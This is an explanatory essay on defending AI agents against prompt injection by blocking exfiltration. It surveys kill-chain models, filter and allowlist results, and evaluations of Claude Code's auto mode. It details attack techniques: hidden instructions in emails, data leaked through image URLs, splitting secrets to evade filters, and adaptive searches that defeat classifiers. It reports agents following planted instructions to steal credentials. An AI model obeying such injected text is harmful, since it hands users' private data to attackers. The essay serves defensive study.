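# Securing AI agents by breaking the last link of the attack chain

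## How an attack on an AI agent unfolds, and what its last step is

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code runner, to act for a user. Agents are open to prompt injection, in which someone adds text to content the model reads and the text makes the model do something its user did not ask for. A common result is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. For this to happen, hostile text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it and gather private data, and then the data has to get out. One strategy for securing agents is to block the last step, the action an attack needs to do harm, because defenders cannot reliably stop the earlier ones.

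*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes how an agent works. The application assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any data the agent has retrieved or stored in memory. The model processes the prompt, plans, and outputs a tool call. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model plans again. Each turn of this loop can bring in outside text, which gives an attacker another opportunity.

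### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Most software keeps commands separate from data. A database that uses parameterised queries, for example, will never run a customer's name as a command, whatever characters the customer types. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line requesting approval, the model bases its predictions on both the recruiter's request and the hidden line.

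*ASIDE* (2025) traces the problem to the model's first layer. An ordinary model converts a token into the same list of numbers, its embedding, whether the token comes from an instruction or from a document. The paper proposes rotating the embeddings of data to mark them as different from instructions from the first layer onward. Models built this way separated the two better, even without special safety training, but the method doesn't guarantee separation as a parameterised query does.

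Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts malicious text in a web page, a shared document or an email and waits for the model to retrieve it. The attacker never writes in the victim's conversation. The paper already mentioned personal assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages based on what they find.

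Injected text has become harder to spot. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as a direct command in a Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent ones resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. One such attack, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, looked like a routine message about a staff restructuring and worked in half of the tests.

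### An invented example

Suppose Dana keeps the books for a small building firm and has an AI assistant that can read and search her mailbox and open web addresses. A stranger wants the firm's bank details.

1. The stranger emails Dana a price list. Below the prices, in white letters on a white background, are a few lines meant for the assistant. They ask for a search of the mailbox for bank details, and then for a picture from the stranger's web server, with the search results added to the picture's address.
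2. Dana asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The application fetches the messages and joins their text, white letters included, to Dana's request.
3. The model follows the hidden lines as if they were part of its task.
4. The model calls the search tool. The tool runs with Dana's permissions, so it finds several messages with account numbers, and their text joins the prompt too.
5. The model writes out the picture's address with the account numbers in it, and the application requests the picture. The stranger's server records the request.

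Dana then reads an accurate summary of her mail and has no reason to suspect anything. By the end of step four, the model was following a stranger's instructions and had collected the firm's bank details in one place, but the stranger had not yet received them. If the request in step five had failed, there would have been no theft. Microsoft used a very similar hypothetical in 2024, in which the attacker targets password-reset emails and an image request sends the data out.

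An attack that starts the same way could end differently, depending on which tools the agent has. In a later post on its defences against indirect prompt injection, Microsoft (2025) says an assistant could also send phishing messages to the user's colleagues or run commands on the user's machine.

### How opening an address sends data

Fetching a picture can give data away through the picture's web address. The browser uses one part of the address to find the server and sends the rest there, so that the server knows which page or picture to return. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If a model puts an account number in the address of a picture on an attacker's server, the attacker can read the number in the log once the browser requests the picture, even if no such picture exists.

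Images are convenient for attackers because the user doesn't have to click anything. An assistant's chat window is often a web page, and when the model's answer contains the code for an image, the browser fetches the image to display it. So even a model with no tool for sending data can leak it through its answer. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. Microsoft also describes leaks through tools, such as when an agent writes private data into a public code repository, and through covert channels, where an attacker learns a single bit from whether the agent called a tool.

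Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how visible such a leak is. They built a test agent that automatically previewed any web page its user mentioned, and they hid instructions in the pages' titles and descriptions. In 480 runs, the agent sent out private data about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The 89% figure can't be assumed to hold for commercial assistants, because the researchers used a small open model and placed the secret directly in its prompt. The 95% figure is more informative, because the theft happens in a network request, which a check on the answer doesn't examine. The researchers also split the secret across several requests, which cut the leakage measurable in any single request by 73% and got past simple filters for outgoing data.

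### The controls and their names

Egress is traffic that leaves a system. Egress control limits it, usually with an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations or actions. The system refuses everything else. If Dana's assistant could have reached only the firm's own servers, the request for the picture would have failed, however persuasive the hidden lines were.

Browsers can enforce such a list. A content security policy is a rule attached to a web page that limits where the page may load images, scripts and other material from. W3C's draft standard, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), recommends the policy as an additional layer of defence and warns that it does not replace careful checking of input. That is sound advice for ordinary websites, where careful checking works. David C argues that checking may never work as well for language models, in which case the policy would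 have to provide more of the protection than its designers intended.

Security engineers also speak of sources and sinks. OpenAI defines a source as a way to influence the system and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. In the example, the email is the source and the ability to request any web address is the sink.

Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it lowers the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail even though the model behaves unpredictably. A classifier that looks for suspicious text is probabilistic, while an allowlist in ordinary code is deterministic because it gives the same result however the attacker words the request. But the guarantee applies only to the attacks the rule covers, which may be fewer than its author thought.

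Díaz and colleagues give the example of a policy engine, ordinary code that intercepts each action before it runs. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. They acknowledge that sending an email after reading a document can be either what the user wants or data theft, and that the two are hard to distinguish with a simple rule.

Controls on the last step are often deterministic, and controls on input are often probabilistic. A confirmation prompt is an exception, because it controls the last step but depends on a person's attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each one.

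### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that an agent is exposed to this kind of theft when it combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Dana's assistant has all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, no way to receive the attacker's instructions, or no way to send the data out.

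In a September 2025 post, Willison (2025) wrote that the exfiltration route is generally the easiest leg to remove, and in June 2026 Willison (2026) called it "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the system far less useful. Dana's assistant would be no use to her if it could not see her mail, and not much better if it read only mail from trusted senders, but it can summarise her mail without loading a picture from an unknown server. Willison's original essay also listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, and noted that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the exfiltration route.

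In the same essay, Willison complicates this claim by describing the ways a tool might send data out as "almost limitless", since any web request, image or link will do. "The exfiltration route" is therefore a large and growing collection of routes, and closing one does not necessarily close the others. A vendor can at least survey the routes in its own product, but users who connect tools from several suppliers have nobody to do that for them.

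### Two places to put the effort

The reason to concentrate on the last step is that some injections can be expected to succeed. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful injection need not harm the customer. David C advises developers to focus more on deterministic limits to what a system can do than on keeping malicious content away from the model. The idea has a precedent in the intrusion kill chain, a model from network defence in which an attacker must complete every stage. OpenAI has also built the idea into a product. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that disables tools an attacker could use to get data out.

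Willison regards a 99% detection rate as a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. Some attacks also contain nothing suspicious to detect. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste ordinary-looking task instructions into Claude Code. The instructions included a request to read a file of credentials and send it to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as egress controls, would have stopped the attack.

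The rival strategy is to recognise hostile input and refuse it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the two main methods, which are training models to ignore injected instructions and running automated systems that scan for them. A model that reliably ignored the hidden lines in Dana's email would protect her whatever the attack's last step was, including steps nobody had thought to block, and it could still use the web freely. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT already fail because the model refuses. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that a dedicated detector caught every variant of the attack it tested, with no false alarms, but that written rules given to the acting model were brittle and depended heavily on their wording.

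Anthropic's own figures can be read either way. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A stronger result followed in the summer of 2026 for Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, found that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in this mode. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode. This mode does not fit neatly into either strategy because it judges actions near the end of the chain, but probabilistically.

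These companies all use more than one strategy, but they disagree about which layer to rely on when the other fails. The answer depends on how often a detector misses attacks when a determined attacker can keep adjusting the text, and on whether a defender can find and close every way out of a system while keeping it useful.

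## What the intrusion kill chain says about where to stop an attack

Defenders of computer networks had to decide where to stop an attack long before AI agents existed. The best-known guide to this decision is the intrusion kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin set out in the 2011 paper *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They wrote about well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal military and commercial secrets. These groups often exploit software flaws that have no patch yet, so antivirus programs and updates are not enough to keep them out.

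The authors took the term from military doctrine, where a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. It is a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. They described an intrusion in the same way, as seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker researches targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
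2. **Weaponisation.** The attacker packs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and a remote-access program into a file such as a PDF.
3. **Delivery.** The file reaches the target as an email attachment, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. **Exploitation.** The attacker's code runs, because of a software flaw or because a user was tricked into running it.
5. **Installation.** The code installs a backdoor, so that the attacker can come back.
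6. **Command and control.** The infected machine contacts a server on the internet, and the attacker uses the connection to give it commands.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker does what they came to do, which is typically to collect data, encrypt it and take it out.

Since an attacker has to get through all seven stages of the kill chain, "Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill ..." concludes that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". If that is right, a defender can choose which stage to block, and the last is as good as any other.

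The paper also contains a matrix of defensive actions, with the seven stages as rows and six things a defender can do to an attacker as columns: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software can detect an exploit, a patch can deny it, and memory protection can disrupt it once it has started. For actions on objectives, the matrix has only three entries: an audit log, limits on network service, and a honeypot (a decoy system). These can record, slow or misdirect a theft, but none of them stops data from leaving.

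The closest match to egress control is a firewall rule, which appears one stage earlier, under command and control. That placement probably made sense in 2011, when an intruder could send stolen files over the same connection that carried the commands, so cutting it stopped both. An attack on an agent often needs no command connection. In the example of Dana's mailbox, the only traffic to the stranger's server was the request that carried the bank details.

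### What the paper recommends

People who cite the paper for its claim about one mitigation often leave out the rest of its advice, much of which favours stopping attacks earlier. Hutchins and colleagues call it essential to move detection and mitigation to earlier stages. A defender who notices an intruder only after the exploit has run has fewer clues, and the intruder may get past the defences next time just by changing the backdoor. Late controls also depend on where the machine is. If someone takes an infected laptop home, the office firewall no longer protects it.

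They also want defenders to cover every stage, and they illustrate why with a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new exploit. In March the attacker gets past the December defences by changing the packaging and delivery route, but reuses the exploit, which the defenders can now stop. By June the defenders have defences at every stage from weaponisation to command and control. One mitigation was enough to stop each attempt, but not the same one each time, and a defender who had relied on blocking delivery would have failed to stop the March attempt.

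The third recommendation is to study attacks that failed. On 3 March 2009, Lockheed Martin's response team caught an email about an aerospace conference, sent to five people, with a PDF that exploited a known but unpatched flaw. A similar email came the next day. On 23 March the team found a third, with a new sender, new recipients, a PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup, and an exploit that neither Microsoft nor any defender had seen. But the attacker had connected from the same internet address as the second time, and the backdoor was identical. The team blocked the email on delivery because it had analyzed the first two, even though they had done no harm.

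This case is better evidence for keeping records than for stopping attacks early. All three backdoors contacted the same server, so a rule blocking that server would presumably have stopped the third attack too. The lesson about records also applies to agents, because an attacker is free to try another route if nobody investigates a blocked request. If Dana's firm had blocked the request for the picture and then investigated it, the firm would have learned that the price list was hostile and could have searched for other messages from the same sender.

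A last-step strategy has to cover more than theft, because the seventh stage does too. Cloppert's earlier six-stage version, in SANS's *Security Intelligence*, ended with a stage called exfiltration, but the 2011 paper also lists damage to the integrity or availability of data, and the use of one machine as a stepping stone to others. Saltzer and Schroeder had already separated unauthorised release, modification and denial of use in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and pointed out that an intruder can modify information without ever seeing it. A rule about outgoing data doesn't stop an agent from deleting a user's files, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that current defences for agents neglect availability in particular.

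So the 2011 paper supports blocking the last step as one measure among several, but not neglecting the others. However, its case for stopping attacks early depends on an assumption that holds less well for agents. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, which lets defenders recognise them. Prompt injections are written in ordinary language, and rewording them takes almost no effort. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, notes that matching known strings fails because many different wordings can lead an agent to the same action. McHugh recommends classifying attacks by the tool or effect the attacker is after, and these are easiest to see near the end of the chain.

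### Where agents fit the older model badly

An attack on an agent can skip many of the steps in the 2011 model. The attacker doesn't have to install a remote-access program, because the agent already runs with the user's permissions and accepts instructions in plain English.

Several stages can also happen at once. If the private data is already in the prompt, as it was in the *Silent Egress* tests, a model can follow the hidden text and write an address containing the data in a single response. In kill chain terms, that response covers exploitation and most of the actions on objectives. A network defender who detected an exploit might disconnect the machine before the intruder found anything valuable. With an agent, there may be nothing to observe between the two stages, so the application has to check the response before acting on it.

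Cloppert had already warned in his post that the stages are not strictly linear and that some can run in parallel. He also observed that an attacker is less likely to succeed when a compromise involves more phases. By the same reasoning, an attack that needs only one response from a model has fewer chances to fail.

### The promptware kill chain

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, drew up a version for language models. They use "promptware" for malicious prompts that behave like malware, and their chain also has seven stages:

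1. **Initial access.** The prompt injection enters the system, either directly from a user or through content the model retrieves.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The attacker gets around the model's safety training, which is usually called jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The injected prompt makes the model reveal which data, tools and connected services it has.
4. **Persistence.** The instructions lodge in the agent's memory or in a data source it keeps consulting, such as an email archive.
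5. **Command and control.** The agent repeatedly fetches new instructions from the internet.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other users, devices or applications.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker steals data, commits fraud, runs code or causes some physical effect.

A network intruder does reconnaissance before breaking in, whereas promptware does it afterwards, using the model's ability to reason about its surroundings. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know in advance which application will read the malicious page.

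In one demonstration, researchers put a malicious prompt in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, and the injected instructions later caused it to open Zoom and stream video of the victim. The attack involved no reconnaissance or command and control. Because Zoom, not the assistant, sent the video, a rule limiting which web addresses the assistant could put in its answers would not have stopped the attack.

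The four researchers classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each one covered. At least 21 covered four or more, though the researchers' breakdown by period adds up to 22. None of the three cases from 2023 covered that many, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case covered more than five of the seven stages. These are prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, so the trend shows what attacks can now do, not how common the longer ones are.

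Initial access and actions on objective are the only stages that all 36 cases share, so they are the only places where a single defence could have stopped every attack. Three cases consisted of just those two stages. Only two cases had command and control that worked through prompts, and 11 had lateral movement, so even a perfect defence at either of those stages would not have affected most of the attacks.

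Schneier and colleagues rule out the first of these. They argue that prompt injection can't be fixed in current language models, and advise defenders to assume that initial access will occur and to break the chain at later steps. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) similarly treats controls on execution as the final boundary when earlier defences fail. But Schneier and colleagues would also limit privilege escalation and reconnaissance, prevent persistence and disrupt command and control, rather than rely on the last stage alone. Their review of existing mitigations found that every kind that prevents an attack outright significantly reduces what the system can do for its users.

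Another difficulty is that the last stage covers several different actions. In the 36 cases, these include leaking a password, transferring cryptocurrency, running code and switching on household devices. McHugh maps the promptware stages to the components of an injection and finds that they correspond many-to-many, that stages are optional, and that they need not run in order. McHugh also allows for attacks with no return channel. One example is a malware sample containing a request that an AI analyst declare it harmless. The request failed against the models that Check Point, a security company, tested, but if it had worked, the attacker would not have needed anything sent back.

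A control does not work well just because it acts late in an attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports tests of 900 attacks, about half of which the model itself stopped. After the model had complied, the agent software around it stopped another 9% of the attacks and let through 27%, about three times as many.

### The arithmetic of tries and exits

If an attack has to pass three independent controls and each misses 20% of attacks, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attempts get through. That is slightly better than one control that misses 1%, and it is the numerical argument for covering every stage of the kill chain.

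The trouble is that attackers can try again. Suppose a defence has a probability *q* of failing on any one occasion, there are *k* occasions, and the failures are independent. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

For a filter that stops 99% of attempts, *q* is 0.01. An attacker has about a 63% chance of getting past it at least once in 100 varied attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. The three layered controls do little better, leaving the attacker about a 91% chance in 300 attempts.

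The same formula applies to exits, because an attacker needs only one. If an agent has 20 alternative ways to send data out, and each has a 5% chance of being open because somebody overlooked it, there is about a 64% chance that at least one is open.

Those two results are worse for filtering than for closing exits, because *k* means something different in each. For the filter, it is the number of attempts, which the attacker chooses. For the exits, it is the number of ways out, which the designer can reduce by removing tools or routing them through a common check. An exit that is really closed also stays closed however often the attacker tries it, while each new wording may get past a filter.

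The table combines the two defences for an attacker who makes 300 attempts. It assumes that anyone who gets past the filter will find an open exit if there is one.

| Filter stops | Possible exits, each 5% likely to be open | Probability that data gets out |
|---|---:|---:|
| 99% of attempts | 20 | 61% |
| 99.9% of attempts | 20 | 17% |
| 99% of attempts | 1 | 5% |
| 99.9% of attempts | 1 | 1% |

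With these numbers, cutting the exits from 20 to one helps more than making the filter ten times better. But the numbers are invented, and making the filter a hundred times better would help more than cutting the exits. The example still shows that a defender who closes 19 of 20 exits and forgets the last has achieved much less than it seems.

These figures assume that attempts and exits fail independently, which is rarely true. If 300 rewordings share a feature the filter detects, it may catch every one, and 95% is too high. If the attacker learns from each refusal, 95% may be too low. Exits can also fail together. If all 20 depend on the same code, the chance that at least one is open could be close to 5% instead of 64%. That is a good reason to send everything through one gate, but a bug in the gate would then open all 20 exits at once.

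### A point that every path must cross

In graph theory, a cut is a set of points that every path from a start to a target must cross. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses a game in which a defender guards points on a map of possible attacks, and shows that the best strategy is to guard the smallest cut. If there is only one path, every point on it is a cut, so one mitigation can break the chain, as in the kill chain model. On such a path, the best point to guard is the one nearest the target, because a guard further back would miss an attacker who had already passed.

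This is a strong argument for blocking the last step when there is only one path. When there are several, the last step of one may not be part of the others, and the defender then needs a set of blocks. In 2002 Jha, Sheyner and Wing proved in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that finding the smallest sufficient set is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. Given a list of attacks and the measures that would stop each one, the defender must choose the fewest measures that stop them all. This is hard for large systems, so they offered an approximate method. For agents, listing the attacks may be harder than choosing the measures, because each new tool can add attacks.

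*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies which defences are enough against a scenario in which compromised agents carry out destructive actions on a large scale. It uses logical conditions rather than probabilities, so it doesn't need the independence assumption. A reliable authorisation gate outside the agent is enough by itself, because every route in the scenario requires the system to grant the action. If the defender can't guarantee that gate, one alternative is to isolate both the channel that triggers the attack and the channel through which agents infect each other, since isolating only one leaves a route open. Well-protected offline backups would also be enough, because they limit the damage after the action. They don't help against exfiltration, because the attacker still has the data after the defender restores a backup.

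A gate works only if nothing can go around it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Recent systems for controlling agents also depend on this. The guarantee in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) holds only if every operation with an outside effect waits for the gate to release it, and *Agenra* (2026) assumes that all relevant sends, writes and delegations pass through a sink in its model. *Stop Means Stop* includes a tool that searches a program for calls that bypass the gate, but the tool misses some, including those inside third-party code. In a stronger version, the operating system refuses any network connection that doesn't go to the gate.

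A monitor's position determines which actions it can check. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor on tool calls can check only the actions an agent declares. If the agent declares that it is running a script, the monitor misses any connection the script then opens. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor at the system's boundary, where all input and output must pass. Even there, a monitor that can only allow or refuse will sometimes refuse legitimate work or let an attack through, because the user's intent can't be known for certain.

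Blocking the last step is enough only if every harmful path passes through the blocked point. If Dana's firm stops her assistant from loading pictures from unknown servers, the original attack fails. But if the assistant can also send email, the stranger could use the hidden lines to ask it to reply to the price list with the account numbers, and the reply would leave through the firm's own mail server. A limit on outgoing mail would stop that, but not a request to delete the month's invoices, because deleting them sends nothing out. A gate in front of all the assistant's tools and connections would cover all three paths, but it would still have to distinguish the stranger's requests from Dana's.

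## How well detecting malicious input works

A gate in front of an agent's tools still needs a way to distinguish a stranger's requests from the user's. Developers try to do this in three main ways, each of which guards a different step.

An input classifier scores each email or web page before the agent's main model reads it. It is usually a small model, trained on harmless text and known attacks. Refusal training teaches the main model to carry on with the user's task even when hostile text is already in its prompt. Action review comes later, when a second model or a person approves or blocks a tool call before it runs. A reviewer can stop an attack whose text looked harmless, because the resulting action may still look wrong. In Dana's case, the reviewer would have to notice the account numbers in the address of a picture.

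### Tests against attackers who adapt

Developers often test such defences on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this reveals little about how well a defence works against an attacker who studies it and adapts. The group, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

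All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker writes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would help.
- **Reinforcement learning** has a language model write the attacks, and updates that model according to the scores.
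- **Search** works like selective breeding, with a language model rewriting the most successful texts so far.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95%; above 95%; 96–98% |
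| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; every case tested; 96% |
| Separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested; 76–95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The researchers tested the other ten on prompt injection.

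Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against this defence and Spotlighting. One text that did beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the hostile task as something the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this, because the model is already treating the hostile task as part of that request.

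The classifiers failed because many of the successful texts did not look hostile. One presented deleting a file as routine company policy. The researchers concluded that a classifier could catch such texts only by also flagging ordinary text much more often, and that combining several classifiers did not solve the problem.

MELON, a cleverer detector, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the outside text. The search attack got past MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked. When the attacker had that knowledge, the search soon found texts that triggered no malicious tool call when the task was a summary, and success rose to 95%.

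Unlike the stranger who emailed Dana, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and their search attack on the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues say they were not measuring how hard each defence is to break, so their results don't mean that 90% of real attacks get through. But a score near zero on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security, since the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% when the attacker was allowed to adapt. The researchers still recommend classifiers as a low-overhead way to block unsophisticated attacks. Commercial classifiers have failed in the same way, as when the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft Copilot got past the classifier Microsoft used to catch such attacks.

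### Why a developed injection resembles a lie

Some vendors sell "AI firewalls", which try to classify the text an agent receives as malicious or ordinary. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that detecting a well-developed injection is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Its example is the staff-restructuring email that worked in half of the tests. The email asked for an employee's details to be sent to a compliance system and stated that the assistant had permission to send them. Office workers send messages like that every day. A filter couldn't identify this one as an attack from the email alone, because that depends on whether the meeting it mentioned took place and whether the company uses that compliance system. The user had also told ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the process for new employees,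 so following the email looked like part of the job.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the employer trains its staff to be careful. It also limits how much each worker can refund, because it expects some of the lies to work.

The comparison with lying applies most strongly to a filter that reads only the incoming text. A reviewer who sees the proposed action can also consider what the user asked for and where the data is about to go. Even a reviewer who believed the email might wonder why a compliance system was at an unfamiliar public address.

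### Warnings in the prompt and rules on the network

*Silent Egress* compared early and late defences. Lan and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which is tiny by current standards. The model sent data out in 423 of 480 runs with hostile pages, and never contacted the attacker's server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. The researchers then took a version of the attack that had worked every time and ran it 30 times against each of several defences.

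| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags and warning together | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Blocklist of suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
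| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most useful. The attacker controlled the model in all 30 runs but received nothing, because the check ran when the tool was about to make the request.

The other rows need more caution. Larger models with recent training resist crude injections far better than this model did, so 57% understates what a defence inside the model can now achieve. The network defences also faced an easy attack, because the researchers deliberately chose an attack address well outside the allowlist, and their blocklist included the word "collect", which appeared in the attack's addresses. Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of fixed test.

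The lower number of attempts in the last two rows is also odd. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a filter is monitoring them, but something else is probably the cause. The filter, as they describe it, inspects the finished request, and nothing in the set-up would reveal it to the model.

Lan and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around an allowlist by sending data through a compromised legitimate site, or through a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere. They suggest adding systems that track which data came from an untrusted source.

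### Claude Code's auto mode

The best published result for detection comes from a system that combines all three methods, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude fetches a web page, a file or the output of a tool, a probe checks the content for attempts to redirect the model. If the probe finds something suspicious, the system adds a warning to the prompt before Claude reads the content. Claude is also trained to resist injection. When Claude proposes an action, a classifier checks it against what the user wanted and blocks it if it appears irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

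Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. This still depends on the classifier recognising that an action is forbidden, so the rule is not deterministic. To help with this, the system looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 injection scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times on versions of the software from July 2026. A successful attack would have led to harm such as data theft, fraud or credential phishing. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a similar review of actions. Trajectory Labs used its own browser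 tools for both products, so the test did not include the protections in either company's browser extension.

The zero success rate seems to be due mostly to the models themselves. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. The Codex figures are better evidence that action review works. Without review, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time, and review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

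### What zero in 720 bounds

Zero successes in 720 attempts does not mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − *p*)^720

This drops below 5% once *p* is above about 0.42%, so the test gives reasonable grounds for believing that the true rate is under 0.42% for attacks like those in the test. At that rate, an attacker with 300 independent attempts would still have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

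Even 0.42% may be too low a limit, because the attempts were not independent. Each scenario ran ten times, and a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs of each scenario always came out the same, the test has only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 4.1%. The right limit is somewhere between 0.42% and 4.1%.

Neither limit applies to an attacker who adapts. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in its results. This is a better test than a list of old attacks because the attacks were new to every model in its results. But nobody rewrote them after seeing them fail against auto mode, and such rewriting sharply raised success rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*. (Carlini, who helped lead the work on adaptive attacks, also contributed to Anthropic's article.)

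Anthropic did let one outside group, the AI safety company Apollo Research, look for weaknesses in the classifier and report back. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted harmful actions into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary use, but it is a more realistic guide than zero to what a determined attacker might find.

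A check also misses any action that doesn't pass through it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of an early version of auto mode on 128 ambiguous system administration tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, often because the agent made the change by editing a file, which did not go through the classifier. Leaving file edits unchecked violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access. The tasks involved unclear permissions rather than an attacker, and Anthropic has changed the system since.

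### Malicious packages

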